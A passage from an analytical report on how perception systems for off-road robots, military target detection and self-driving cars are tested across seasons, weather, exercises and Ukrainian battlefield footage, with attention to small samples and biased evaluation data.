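They tested localization, meaning how well the robot can track its position, by building a map on one visit and using it on another. The errors below are percentages of the distance traveled, with a map made on January 29:

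| Date of the test drive | Lidar | Stereo camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 29 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| March 10 | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| June 26 | 11.7% | 8.8% |
| August 20 | 4.0% | 1.3% (partial drive) |
| October 14 | 46.5% | 0.9% |
| November 3, at night in rain | 4.3% | Failed |

Season alone doesn't explain the errors. With lidar, the January map worked well in August but failed in October, on the day the camera did best. Boxan and colleagues trace the October failure to a sharp turn at an intersection where the January map contained high snowbanks. Fresh snow had less effect. In late November, after a storm had left 40 centimeters, the lidar errors were hardly higher than in summer.

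A tester who compared only January with August would have concluded that the lidar method could handle the change of season. Detector tests could use the same design by training a model on each season in turn and scoring it on all the others. FoMo can't support this yet because its ground truth is the robot's position, and nobody has labeled the objects in its images.

| Dataset | Sites | Seasons and weather | Labels | Scores across conditions |
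| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORAD-3D | Many places in China | Spring to winter, with sun, rain, fog and snow | Drivable ground, 3D shape, driven path | None by weather |
| GOOSE | A fairly small part of Germany | All four seasons | 64 classes | None by season |
| GOOSE-Ex (the added images) | Other German sites | One year | Same 64 classes | New sites and machines |
| FoMo | One forest in Quebec | 12 visits in one year | Position | One visit's map against other visits |

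### Few sites, short courses and single winters

The three studies by Nye, Triest, Sivaprakasam and their colleagues come from one group and share authors, software and test vehicles, so their agreement on many points is not independent confirmation. Triest and colleagues want trials in more kinds of landscape before they call the method general.

The courses are also too short to measure reliability. By the reasoning used earlier for breakdowns, even a 1.4-kilometer run without interventions would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the vehicle averages more than about 470 meters between them. To demonstrate RACER's second-phase target of one intervention every 10 kilometers, a team would need to drive about 30 kilometers without any.

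The small counts make it hard to rank the methods. If two versions of TravSUITE were equally good, their five interventions would split four to one or more unevenly about 38 percent of the time. The difference between 16 and 2 interventions in the satellite-image study is much less likely to be luck. Equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 800, assuming the interventions are independent. The difference between 6 and 2 could easily be luck.

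A single winter also doesn't represent all winters. Nye and colleagues tested in 6 to 9 inches of snow, while the Quebec forest had over a meter that year and can have two. A light vehicle might drive through nine inches but get stuck in a meter, as the Quebec robot sometimes did. Testing at one site over several winters would show how much the scores change from year to year, but none of these teams has published such a comparison. There is far more winter driving data from road cars, mostly on plowed and marked roads.

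### What large pretrained vision models add

All three Carnegie Mellon systems use RADIO, a large vision model that others pretrained on huge general image collections. The robotics teams reuse its features instead of training a network from scratch to recognize grass or gravel. Such collections almost certainly include snow, so models like RADIO might cover some conditions missing from a team's own recordings.

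Some evidence supports this. *WildOS* (2026) describes a robot that drove off-road and among buildings without retraining, although the part that chooses where to explore was trained on only 350 labeled images. The paper describes only a few runs and doesn't give success rates for each kind of terrain. On the German data, *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2025) reports 84.5 percent mIoU with a large pretrained network, which took second place. That is well above the 70.2 percent from 2023, but the challenge combined the original and added images, and its training data included every season.

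In held-out tests, snow was still the hardest condition for Nye and colleagues' best model, and the F1 score of Sivaprakasam and colleagues' system fell by almost a third in the new environment, even though both systems used pretrained features. Pretrained models have probably improved performance in unfamiliar conditions and reduced the labeling needed, but nobody has shown that they make systems perform as well in unfamiliar seasons as in familiar ones.

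Researchers could check this without collecting new data, because the published part of GOOSE has 8,790 labeled images grouped by recording day. They could train one network from scratch and another on pretrained features, each with and without the winter images, and test all four on the same held-back winter days. If leaving out the winter images reduced accuracy much less for the pretrained network, an army could reasonably spend less on collecting snow images for training, though it would still need some for testing.

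## Military exercises as places to collect data and test perception

Most of the off-road recordings used in those season experiments come from a single vehicle driving through nearly empty country, and nobody in them is trying to hide. A military exercise is closer to what a detector would face in war, because whole units maneuver for days or weeks, often against soldiers playing the enemy. But armies hold exercises to train their units, so anyone who wants to record images or test software has to work around the training.

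### What soldiers add and what testers lose

The Army sent more than 8,500 soldiers to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise in July 2026 at the National Training Center in the desert at Fort Irwin, California. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes scouts hiding behind ridgelines, Bradley fighting vehicles raising plumes of dust, and smoke that simulated artillery fire. One platoon improvised by putting sunshades over its Bradleys to thwart drones, as both sides have done in Ukraine. The sunshades would change how the vehicles look from above, and testers who had listed their targets months earlier might not have thought to include them.

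Exercises with allies also bring together a wider mix of equipment than most test centers own. The US Army tried out robotic combat vehicles during an exercise in Germany with 5,600 troops from more than ten countries (Aliotta, 2022, *US Army tests ground robotics in multinational exercise*).

In return, testers give up most of their control. They can't have two units repeat a battle in better light. Returning a year later wouldn't repeat the test either because, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the regiment that plays the enemy at Fort Irwin keeps changing its technology and tactics. Testers must also accept the weather on the scheduled training dates, which in the Mojave in July meant afternoons above 100°F (38°C).

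Drone crews at Fort Irwin had to share airspace with the division's other aircraft, so they made many short flights at close range. The Bolt-M attack drone has an advertised range of more than 12 miles, but one infantryman had flown it less than half that far. Images from such flights would include few distant targets, which are often the hardest to detect. The Bolt-M also overheated if it stayed in the air too long. Soldiers laid iced T-shirts over hot equipment, which would invalidate a controlled heat test.

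The division kept manufacturers out of the training area because it wanted soldiers to fight without contractor support. This made the exercise more realistic but made faults harder to diagnose. When a soldier reported a 30-second delay with the Rogue 1 drone, a spokesperson for its maker, Teledyne FLIR, called the problem "suspect". The company had nobody on site to check whether the operator or the drone was at fault. In August the Army's test command was still working on its results and had none to share, DefenseScoop reported.

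### RACER vehicles in two exercises

Soldiers used vehicles from DARPA's RACER program in two exercises in late 2025. The first was a breaching demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, where the 36th Engineer Brigade practiced clearing a lane through a minefield. The program's 12-ton tracked vehicle towed a line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across the mines.

Soldiers began rehearsing on October 1, according to Janes. *Army engineers to integrate unmanned DARPA vehicle to clear mines* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that the vehicle first towed a trailer early that month. *MARS Project Demonstration* (Villalobos, 2025) dates the live firing before an audience to October 30. A month of rehearsal is reasonable when explosives are involved, but it probably means the vehicle drove over familiar ground.

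The public accounts leave some doubt about how independently the vehicle drove. DARPA says RACER vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in its final tests and demonstrations that fall. Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, calls the vehicle "semi-autonomous" and says it carried the 1,000-pound charge across rugged terrain to its firing point. Both descriptions could be accurate if a soldier chose the destination and the vehicle found its own way there. Neither source gives the distance, speed, number of runs or number of interventions.

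The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the vehicle can tow a charge into position and that soldiers can work with it, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the vehicle's perception fails. The Army Reserve planned a more informative trial for Northern Strike 2026, an exercise in Michigan. According to the U.S. Army's *From manned breach to robotic maneuver*, its staff would record time, fuel and manpower for crewed and robotic breaches side by side. The comparison would be useful for judging perception if they also counted interventions and missed obstacles.

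In November, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at the National Training Center, used the smaller RACER buggies, which they had fitted with surveillance equipment, for long-range reconnaissance against a visiting unit. Thomas Sakell of DARPA photographed them using the buggies on November 5. An armored brigade was training against the regiment at about that time, according to the U.S. Army's *Black Jack brigade drives Transforming in Contact at NTC rotation 26-02*.

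A sergeant told DARPA that the system was "working very well for what we need it to". His opinion is useful because he didn't build the vehicles and used them against opponents who were free to react. But DARPA doesn't report how far the buggies drove, how many opposing vehicles they found or how many they missed. It is also unclear whether the targets were picked out by software or by soldiers watching the video. Because DARPA had already held at least three of its eight RACER experiments at Fort Irwin, the exercise wasn't a test on unfamiliar terrain.

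### EDGE and the winter exercises

The Experimental Demonstration Gateway Event (EDGE) brings companies to Yuma to show drones, including "launched effects", which are small drones that aircraft or vehicles release while moving. The 2024 event lasted three weeks and ended in late September. Brigadier General Cain Baker, who led the team that ran it, told the U.S. Army that "there's no pass or fail at EDGE" and described it as a chance for vendors to try their products in a natural environment.

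Baker said Yuma had supplied EDGE with a simulated array of enemy threats, enough airspace to fly realistic distances, and instruments whose data would help the Army write its requirements. Such an exercise suits a young technology, because companies will attempt more if a failure doesn't lose them a contract. But without a pass mark or published scores, a company can truthfully say that its drone flew at EDGE even if the drone's camera found nothing.

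Winter exercises can offer a range of conditions that might take a whole season to occur at a test center. More than 8,000 soldiers trained across Alaska from February 8 to 22, 2024, with two battalions playing the enemy. *8,000+ soldiers tested in large-scale combat in the Arctic* (South, 2024) reports temperatures from −40°F to 40°F (−40°C to 4°C) and vehicles crossing snow, mud and waterlogged ground. Some of that range may reflect differences between places rather than changes at one place, but a team with cameras on the vehicles could have recorded both deep cold and a thaw within two weeks. The cameras could not have recorded the simulated brigades that were added to both sides.

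The division's commander said its five new tracked carriers performed well. Public accounts of such exercises usually give little more detail than that. An exercise designed for cold may not be held in winter. DVIDS's *SOCNORTH International partners observe experimental resupply test during Arctic Edge 25* (2025) describes a biennial exercise meant to test readiness in extreme cold, but its 2025 edition took place in August.

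Cold can also bias the images collected in an exercise. According to Breaking Defense (2025), soldiers tried 144 drones in a winter exercise in Germany, and the cold sharply reduced the flying time of short-range models but hardly affected medium- and long-range ones. If the longer-range drones also fly higher, a winter collection would contain too many distant views from above and too few close ones.

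In December 2026, the Army was planning to test supply-hauling robots at Northern Operational Resilience and Technology Hardening, an event at Camp Ripley, Minnesota. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports the plan, so there are no results yet. The camp is an established site for cold-weather training. *Air National Guard Conducts Arctic Training in Minnesota* (Flanagan, 2025) describes a two-week course there in extreme cold.

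Camp Ripley doesn't have arctic light, though it may be cold enough to test batteries and tires. At about 46° north, the noon sun in late December is about 20° above the horizon, and a three-meter truck casts a shadow eight meters long. At Fort Greely, the sun is less than 3° above the horizon at that time, and the same truck's shadow would be more than 50 meters long on level ground. A robot that navigates by camera could therefore do well in Minnesota and still have trouble in Alaska.

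*U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scheduled GroundBreaker 1, a joint demonstration, for mid-October 2026 at Camp Grafton, North Dakota. The event offered another chance to run ground robots in northern weather, although October there is usually too early for lasting snow.

### Scarlet Dragon and Maven's detection rate

Few exercises have focused on machine recognition of targets as much as Scarlet Dragon, a series the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020. In an early trial, an algorithm had to use commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank in the open at the corps's base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The corps has since used the series to develop the Maven Smart System, which runs recognition models on images from satellites and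 other sensors and highlights possible targets for people to review.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting, gives a rare public detection result for Maven. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. Maven's training data emphasized deserts, and the system did worse in other environments.

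Even if each side had examined only 50 separate objects, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But the summary doesn't give the number of objects, the weather or the number of false alarms. A system that finds 60 percent of vehicles could save analysts a lot of work if it raises few false alarms, but it might waste their time if it also marks hundreds of sheds. The figures are probably also out of date, because developers update the system frequently.

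Other results from the series concern speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The corps's commander judged progress by how efficiently the unit handled targets. That is a fair measure of the whole process, but a team can quickly process the targets it is shown without knowing how many the software missed.

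More recent accounts contain even fewer numbers. At Scarlet Dragon 26-1 in December 2025, radars tracked helicopters and drones, and helicopter pilots practiced identifying small drones. The U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* gives no detection rates and quotes an officer who said the exercise had no "defined timelines or deliverables".

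### From a recording to a better model

Images from an exercise can improve a model only if they reach the people who train it, and several obstacles can delay them. A team needs permission to put recorders on vehicles that soldiers are using, and allied armies may not want anyone to keep infrared images of their tanks. The recordings may also be classified because they reveal tactics or how far a sensor can see. Probasco describes how Maven partly addresses this problem by limiting what each user sees based on role and clearance, which helped NATO members join an exercise in 2023.

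Someone then has to work out what the images contain. Many vehicles at large training centers carry satellite trackers so that instructors can review the battle, and the tracker logs provide part of the ground truth without extra work. But they are less accurate than a survey. If a tracker reports every five seconds, a truck driving at 30 kilometers an hour travels 42 meters between entries, perhaps six times its own length. Software can estimate the positions in between on a straight road, but not reliably when the driver swerves behind a bush.

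A log also records where a vehicle was, not whether a camera could see it. Scoring a detector from the log alone would produce several errors:

| What happened | Score from the log alone | Fair score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck in plain view, not reported | Miss | Miss |
| Truck behind a ridge, not reported | Miss | Leave out |
| Truck without a tracker, reported | False alarm | Correct detection |
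| Inflatable decoy reported as a tank | False alarm | False alarm, noted as a decoy |

A terrain map can identify most of the trucks behind ridges. Someone has to look at the image to judge whether dust, smoke or a camouflage net is hiding a truck. They may overlook a well-hidden truck that the log would have revealed, so the log and the human labels are most useful together.

Labeling on this scale is expensive. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven program, gave the company Enabled Intelligence a labeling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. The contract covers data for training vision models used in surveillance and reconnaissance, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026).

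Scarlet Dragon is a documented case of an exercise leading to a better model. Its developers worked in 90-day cycles that ended with an exercise, and they had direct contact with the soldiers. During one period, soldiers noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm's performance, although it still worked. They told the developers, who improved it across different kinds of weather. Probasco learned of this from interviews and doesn't report the kind of weather or any before-and-after scores. The case is convincing evidence that the feedback reached the developers, but it doesn't show how much the model improved or whether it would work in weather the soldiers hadn't encountered.

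At Project Convergence, the feedback was less direct. Evaluators matched soldiers' complaints with digital logs from the Army's new command network, and observers wrote down what soldiers said about the drones. An engineer may be able to fix an overheating drone from a written note, but a note that a detector missed a truck is of little use for retraining without the image. DefenseScoop's account doesn't mention any images going back to developers.

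### Battlefield video from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more images of real military vehicles than any exercise. By December 2024, OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system, had collected two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024). Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports over 9,000 Ukrainian drones in the air.

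In March 2026, Ukraine began letting allies train AI models on its battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes direct access to more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes added daily. The two-million-hour total matches OCHI's figure from 18 months earlier, so it may be out of date.

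The access is also less direct than that suggests. Companies receive data selected for their needs while the government keeps control of the full database, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, from the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, explains that developers send their training code to a secure platform, which trains the model, and that they can't copy the footage. This protects Ukrainian positions and tactics but could make it harder for developers to inspect the images and find out why a model fails.

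Only a small part of the footage seems to be labeled. Ukraine's defense ministry reports "millions" of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Ten million frames would make only 93 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. Even if annotators labeled just one frame per second, ten million frames would cover about 2,800 hours, or 0.14 percent of the two million hours.

Such a dataset would still be far richer than the public target databases. Suppose it has five million frames, 100 from each of 50,000 flights. If frames from the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for the night-vision database gives an effective sample size of about 99,000, compared with 36 for one vehicle in that database. The real figure would be lower, because many flights cover the same stretch of front, often on the same day.

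Developers told Euromaidan Press that the footage varies widely in quality, that units store it in scattered databases, and that cleaning and labeling it costs more than collecting it. One developer said that spotting a large attack drone far away and tracking a quadcopter at 200 meters are different tasks that need separate training data and tests.

The Ukrainian data is attractive mainly because it contains things no test range would have built. Resilience Media mentions camouflaged drone launchers and Russian "turtle tanks", which carry an improvised metal shell against drones. The data also reflects changes in the enemy's equipment, whereas a field collection shows vehicles only as they were that year. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 for access to one of the Ukrainian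 databases and is considering using it to help identify targets.

Little evidence has been published on how well the resulting models work. Vezha, a Ukrainian tool that looks for targets in drone video, runs on about 50,000 video streams and helps detect thousands of potential targets a month, according to UNITED24 Media. The outlet doesn't report how many of those were real or how many targets the tool missed.

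### One theater and the targets that crews found

Enabled Intelligence began selling its own collection of Ukrainian footage, more than half a million hours of it, in June 2026. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that buyers get "every weather condition, every terrain type", but Ukraine has no rainforest, hot desert or polar night. Kant didn't disclose where the footage came from, so buyers may have trouble checking which months and sectors it covers. The company describes all of it as labeled, but half a million hours at 30 frames a second is 54 billion frames. People can't have labeled more than a tiny fraction by hand, so most labels must be sparse or come from software.

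Most of Ukraine is humid temperate under the Army's environment classes, and none of the three extreme-climate centers represents that class. The footage from Ukraine therefore fills a gap for the U.S. Army, but it is much less useful for a war in the Pacific or the Arctic. *The Combat Data Market*, an opinion piece by ghostfleet, warns that models may inherit the blind spots of one war, and names jungle cover and Pacific islands among the places where the footage may not apply. The Defense Post makes a similar argument about drones in general, saying that jungle shortens their line of sight and arctic cold degrades their optics and batteries.

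The footage is also a biased sample of conditions in Ukraine, because it contains only what drone crews recorded. Crews fly when the weather allows, and they follow vehicles they have already noticed. A well-hidden tank may never appear, or may appear unlabeled in a corner of the image.

Suppose crews notice and label 90 of 100 vehicles in the open and 30 of 100 under camouflage. A detector that finds 90 percent of the open vehicles and 50 percent of the camouflaged ones would find 96 of the 120 labeled vehicles, or 80 percent, but only 140 of all 200, or 70 percent. Even the 70 percent figure is generous, because it assumes that the camouflaged vehicles the crews overlooked are no harder for software to find than the ones they noticed.

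An exercise can reveal missed vehicles better than a war can, because the exercising army knows where its own vehicles were. Testers could run a detector trained on Ukrainian video during a force-on-force exercise, then use the position logs to look for vehicles that neither the crews nor the software had noticed.

### Reproducing the jamming in Alaska

The Pentagon has tried to reproduce some of Ukraine's conditions on its own ranges, mainly the jamming of radio and satellite navigation. In late June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial firms, took five companies to a range near Fort Wainwright in Alaska for four days. Most of their drones and radios had never operated outside a laboratory. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that they struggled at first to keep track of targets and follow their routes,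 partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature.

The organizers let the companies change their systems between flights to see whether they could fix a failure overnight, and several improved during the four days. This is a good way to choose a supplier, but, as in RACER's Texas experiment, changes between runs make it hard to judge reliability.

The unit has also started a prize competition, Project G.I., that includes live demonstrations with military operators under disrupted communications. Another group is looking for ways to make such tests easier to arrange. Jamming can disrupt aircraft and telephones far beyond the test range, so testers need approval under Pentagon, Federal Aviation Administration and Federal Communications Commission rules.

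The Alaskan trial reproduced the war's jamming but few of its other conditions. It took place in late June, when central Alaska has almost continuous daylight and no snow on low ground. A drone that loses its navigation signal may have to find its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which is much harder when snow covers the landmarks. To test navigation over snow, the companies would have to return in winter with batteries that last in the cold and new approvals for the jammers.

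## Winter and bad-weather testing of civilian self-driving cars

Companies that want to sell driverless rides in cold cities have to collect winter data year after year and decide when their cars are ready to carry passengers in snow. Their work is the best-documented example of extending learned perception to new climates. Armies can copy only part of it, because the cars drive on paved roads among people who want to be seen.

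### Design domains and staged release

An operational design domain is the stated conditions in which an automated vehicle should work. It usually covers the area, types of road, speed, time of day and weather. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of one city, at any hour, in rain but not in snow. The company can then widen one limit at a time, for example by adding freeways.

Like a climatic design category, a design domain defines the weather that equipment must survive, but it also defines when operators should stop using the equipment. This works only if someone notices in time that conditions are outside the domain and the car has a safe response, such as pulling over.

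Companies usually enter a new city or climate in stages:

1. People drive the cars by hand and record sensor data.
2. The software drives while a safety driver sits ready to take over.
3. The software drives with nobody at the wheel, in limited conditions.
4. The company admits more passengers and widens the limits as results come in.

If conditions fall outside the limits, the company pauses the service.

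Denver is a recent example. In July, Metzger (2026) reported in *No-mo drivers* that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, would begin fully driverless rides there within weeks, ten months after launching in the city. Public rides began on September 1 for selected users of its app, with others to be added on a rolling basis, according to Prentzel (2026) in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*. Removing the driver in summer is sensible, but although the ten months included one winter, the public service opened before the cars had been through a Denver winter without a driver.

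### Waymo's winter program

Waymo (2017) described testing in Michigan, where snow can fall as powder, dense flakes or slanting sleet and leave anything from roadside banks to a layer of ice. Waymo (2019) listed 25 test cities, including snowy Novi in Michigan and rainy Miami, and described work on detecting other road users in Arizona dust storms. Waymo opened to the public in Denver almost nine years after the Michigan post.

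*Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) is Waymo's fullest account of its winter work. By October 2025, the company's cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Waymo was also expanding its operations in Detroit, Denver and Washington, D.C. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip. Cars also share weather data with the rest of the fleet in the same city.

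Waymo combines this driving with closed-course tests, in which cars lose traction on ice. It also simulates events too rare to wait for, such as the snowfall that hit New Orleans the previous winter.

Tens of thousands of miles is far more snow driving than any of the off-road studies included, but even 90,000 snowy miles would be less than 0.1 percent of the more than 100 million miles Waymo had driven without a driver by then. Waymo doesn't say in the post how many of the snowy miles had a person at the wheel, how often that person intervened, or how well the software detected pedestrians in snow. The company wrote the post for future customers and city officials, so it is better evidence of the method than of the results.

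Keeping the sensors clear has been part of the work throughout. Waymo (2021) described water-repellent films, air flow shaped around the sensors, puffs of air, and wipers. Waymo (2024) said each sensor on its sixth-generation system has its own protection because the cars spend long periods outdoors with nobody to clean them. This protection is based partly on lessons from winter road trips. The 2025 account also describes heating elements meant to let a car continue without pulling over.

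Waymo (2026) announced in February that its sixth-generation system would begin driving without a person at the wheel and would allow service in places with extreme winter weather. The radar uses new algorithms for rain and snow, according to CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement.

Self-driving cars can struggle in winter even when their sensors are clean. Westword reports that uneven plowing and partly covered roads cause trouble because the software has difficulty detecting curb edges and snowbanks. A source it quotes describes black ice as "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Waymo was also still working out where passengers could get in and out around snowbanks.

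### What is in service now

Waymo's driverless service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In late October, the company announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The additions were in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which gets much snow.

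Denver gets snow, and Waymo's driverless service there has just begun its first winter open to the public. The company's system is designed for snow, but there is no public record of how well the service works in it. Public accounts don't yet show whether driverless cars have carried passengers in Denver in falling snow, or how much snow would lead Waymo to pause the service.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18, 2026, because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Several of its cars had already blocked traffic because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, the company paused service again before a storm arrived, acting on forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides, after city officials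 had asked people to avoid nonessential travel (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

The first pause shows how hard it is to enforce a weather limit. Waymo's cars routinely drive in rain, and a citywide rainfall figure doesn't show which streets are flooded. A car may detect the water only when it reaches it, and its cameras and lidar can't easily measure the depth. The second pause avoided this problem by stopping every car in the region, including those on streets that would have stayed dry.

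Regulators can also narrow a design domain for reasons unrelated to climate. Earlier in November, California temporarily barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them, according to ABC News, entered an active freeway construction zone.

### Canadian winter drives

Companies publish little of their winter data, but universities have released several collections. Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020) recorded 75 drives in and around Waterloo, Ontario, covering about 20 kilometers, for the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (CADC). Their car carried a lidar and eight cameras. The dataset has 7,000 frames with labeled objects, taken about a third of a second apart.

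All of the recordings come from three days in March 2018 and February 2019, which limits the weather they cover. If frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for the night-vision database gives an effective sample size of about 148.

The logging is a more useful model for armies. Pitropov and colleagues noted whether snow covered the road (it did on 57 of the 75 drives) and measured snowfall with the lidar itself. They counted the lidar points that a filter identified as snowflakes within a box eight meters square around the sensor. A count of 25 to 249 meant light snow, and 750 or more meant extreme snow. A vehicle could use such a count to check whether the snow exceeded its limit, although each type of lidar would need its own thresholds.

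The University of Toronto has run a longer program. For *Boreas*, Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022) drove mainly one suburban route from November 2020 to November 2021, in sun, rain and falling snow, and at night. They recorded 44 drives, an average of one every eight days, covering more than 350 kilometers. Because the buildings and streets stay the same, most of the differences between drives come from season, weather and traffic. The Quebec forest study used the same approach off-road.

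Burnett and colleagues' Boreas dataset includes 326,180 labeled boxes around cars, other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all from drives in sunny weather. Researchers can use Boreas to test how well a car tracks its position in snow, but they would have to label the snowy drives themselves to test whether it detects pedestrians.

*Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) then added more places, with 60 drives on nine routes between December 2024 and September 2025, totaling 643 kilometers. The routes include a forest road, a tunnel and more than 50 kilometers of continuous freeway, and one drive took place in a snowstorm. On five of the ten farm-road drives, the team followed another car so that it would raise dust in front of the sensors.

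Many leading methods for tracking a car's position did much worse on the harder routes. Lisus and colleagues conclude that developers had fitted these methods too closely to simple driving environments. They say a team with a fixed budget must choose between visiting many places and returning often to a few. Driving each of nine routes about seven times is a compromise. Driving one route 60 times would have shown the effects of weather more clearly, but not how the methods work in a tunnel.

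### Training without snow

Civilian data also provides a comparison that most of the off-road studies lacked, between models trained with and without winter. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tested lidar detectors on CADC's real snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) gives four scores for cars after each kind of training:

| Training data | Range of the four scores for cars in snow |
| --- | --- |
| KITTI, a clear-weather dataset | 6.8 to 18.4 |
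| nuScenes, clear weather only | 5.9 to 16.4 |
| KITTI and CADC | 32.6 to 45.8 |
| CADC only | 47.9 to 56.9 |

Training on snow made a very large difference, but snow wasn't the only difference between the datasets. KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and CADC's has 32, so detectors trained on KITTI were also tested on sparser images. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams too, and training on it produced equally poor scores, so the number of beams can't fully explain the difference. However, nuScenes and CADC were recorded in different cities with different sensor models. The scores after training on CADC are probably also too high, because all of CADC's snow fell on the same three days.

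### Why detection can improve in heavier snow

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that detectors' average precision tended to rise with snowfall in both CADC and a collection made in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, although one would expect it to fall. They sorted the frames by the number of lidar points that came from snowflakes, then ran five detectors on them.

In the Michigan data, average precision was higher in the heavy-snow frames than in the light-snow ones, even after Yang and Bos digitally removed the snowflakes. Removing them improved average precision by about 6.7 percent, so the falling snow itself did not help. Precision rose because the cars returned more laser points in the heavier snow. Snow lying on a car makes it larger and scatters light in all directions, while smooth paint can reflect a pulse away from the sensor. A separate controlled study by the same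 researchers found both effects by comparing snow-covered and clean vehicles.

This complicates the advice to score a model by weather, because a tester who looked only at snowfall would wrongly conclude that these detectors become safer in a storm. Testers should also record each target's distance, its number of lidar points and whether it has snow on it, and compare similar targets. For example, a truck that has just left a heated garage and has no snow on it might be harder for a lidar to detect in heavy snow than the parked cars around it.

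Two reports of "heavy snow" may describe different weather, because researchers count snow points over different areas. The original CADC scale runs to 1,500 snow points near the car, while Yang and Bos counted up to 4,447 across the whole forward view in the same recordings.

### Fog on the road and in a chamber

For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometers through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland looking for bad weather, on two-week trips in February and December 2019. They labeled about one frame in a hundred, which gave 5,500 frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog and 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 meters).

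Dense fog makes up about 9 percent of the labeled frames, but it was probably a smaller share of the driving. The 1.4 million recorded frames, at ten a second, last only 39 hours. Covering 10,000 kilometers in that time would require an average speed of 257 kilometers an hour, so the cameras can't have recorded the whole trip. At a more plausible 80 kilometers an hour, the driving would have taken 125 hours. The 1,000 dense-fog frames each represent about ten seconds, for a total of 2.8 hours, or roughly 2 percent of the driving time if the team recorded all the dense fog it met.

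Even 2 percent is high compared with typical driving in North America, where thick fog is present only 0.01 percent of the time, according to an estimate cited by Bijelic and colleagues. At that rate, 125 hours of driving would include 45 seconds of thick fog. Winter trips through northern Europe evidently involved much more.

The team also recorded in a fog chamber, a closed hall filled with artificial fog. They used visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 meters, with day and night lighting, and recorded 35,000 frames, or just under an hour of data. They labeled 1,500 of these, more than all the labeled dense-fog frames from 10,000 kilometers of road.

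In the chamber, they measured how much detail each sensor still recorded as the fog thickened. On the road, they measured how well detectors found cars. The two kinds of result can be compared only sensor by sensor. The road scores below are average precision, in percent, for the cars that are easiest to see:

| Sensor | Effect of fog in the chamber | Road, clear | Road, dense fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
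| Lidar | Severe loss | 73.5 | 29.0 |
| Color camera | Loss of detail | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| Gated camera | Little loss | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Radar | Little loss | 10.3 | 16.3 |
| All four combined | Not measured | 89.8 | 87.7 |

(A gated camera sends out a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter after a short delay, so it ignores light scattered back by nearby fog.)

Lidar did worse in fog on the road, as the chamber tests had suggested. Those tests also suggested that color cameras would do worse, but the camera detector scored slightly higher in dense fog on the road than in clear weather. Bijelic and colleagues explain that scores can rise because the scene changes with the weather. For example, when there is less traffic, fewer cars block the view of others. The road fog was also thinner than the chamber fog, with visibility of up to 100 meters. Drivers switch on their lights in fog, which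 may help a camera detect cars. The people who labeled the images may also have left out cars that they couldn't see.

The road scores therefore can't show how much of a change is due to fog. A team with access to a chamber could run the same detector there and on a road, with the same cars parked at the same distances.

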